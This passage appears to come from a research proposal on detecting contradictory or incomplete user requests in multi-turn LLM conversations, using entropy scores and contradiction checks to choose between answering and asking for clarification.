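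One could build these conversations from Laban and colleagues' split requests. The pieces after the first can come in any order. Removing one of them makes the request incomplete, and adding an altered copy of one makes it contradictory. To keep the length the same, an irrelevant remark can replace each removed piece, and an exact repeat can replace each altered copy in the versions without a contradiction.

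### The closest existing data

The programming tasks used by Wu and colleagues already come close to the four versions. Each task has complete, incomplete and inconsistent forms, and some also have a form with both faults. The faults may interact, since DeepSeek Coder rarely asked about incomplete requests that were also inconsistent. However, the tasks are single requests, and the study counted questions instead of measuring uncertainty. A model that rarely asks about contradictions may still give more varied answers when a request contains one.

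*ClarifyMT-Bench* has the conversations that those tasks lack. Its simulated users sometimes give vague replies and sometimes contradictory ones, so it could provide examples of both kinds. Comparing uncertainty scores on these examples would require matching the two groups for length, subject and number of turns. Otherwise a score might appear to detect contradictions when it only reflects some other difference between the groups.

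Laban and colleagues' conversations contain many conflicts between the model's guesses and details the user gives later, but the conflicts aren't labeled. Someone could test ERGO's assumption directly by marking the turn where each wrong guess first appears and the turn where the user contradicts it, and obtaining token probabilities for the same turns. If entropy rises when the user contradicts a guess but stays level when the user adds a compatible detail, the jumps would be evidence of conflict. If it rises equally in both cases, they would show only that the conversation had changed.

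### Choosing a response

The rule by Tang and colleagues uses the number of valid answers to decide whether the model abstains, answers or asks, and it doesn't treat conflicts separately. If a user has named both Friday and Saturday for a train, the model may treat the two days as two readings and ask which one the user means. That would usually work, though the question might not mention that the user gave both. If the model instead looks for a train that satisfies every statement, it finds none and abstains, although a short question could have resolved the conflict.

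A system with an entropy score and a separate contradiction check could choose more precisely. The table is again a proposal.

| Entropy | Contradiction check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None found | Answer |
| High | None found | Ask for the missing detail, or look it up if the user is unlikely to know it |
| High or low | Two statements by the user conflict | Repeat both and ask which is right |
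| High or low | The user's plans or wishes conflict with the model's guess | Drop the guess and answer again from the user's messages |

Low entropy shouldn't cancel a warning from the contradiction check, because the model may have followed one statement without mentioning the other. In the first row, a consistent guess at a missing detail can still go undetected. The system would need another check to catch it, such as comparing answers across possible clarifications.

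ERGO and the mediator suit the last row of the table because both rewrite the user's messages and leave out the model's guesses. They are less suitable when the user has contradicted themselves. The mediator must produce a finished request without commentary, so it can't ask the user a question. One of its example guidelines is to delete words such as "actually" and keep only the user's final details. This correctly applies the revision when a user who said Friday then writes, "Actually, Saturday." But if the user named Saturday by mistake, the rewritten request could contain only the wrong day, and the model answering it would have no sign that the user had first said Friday.
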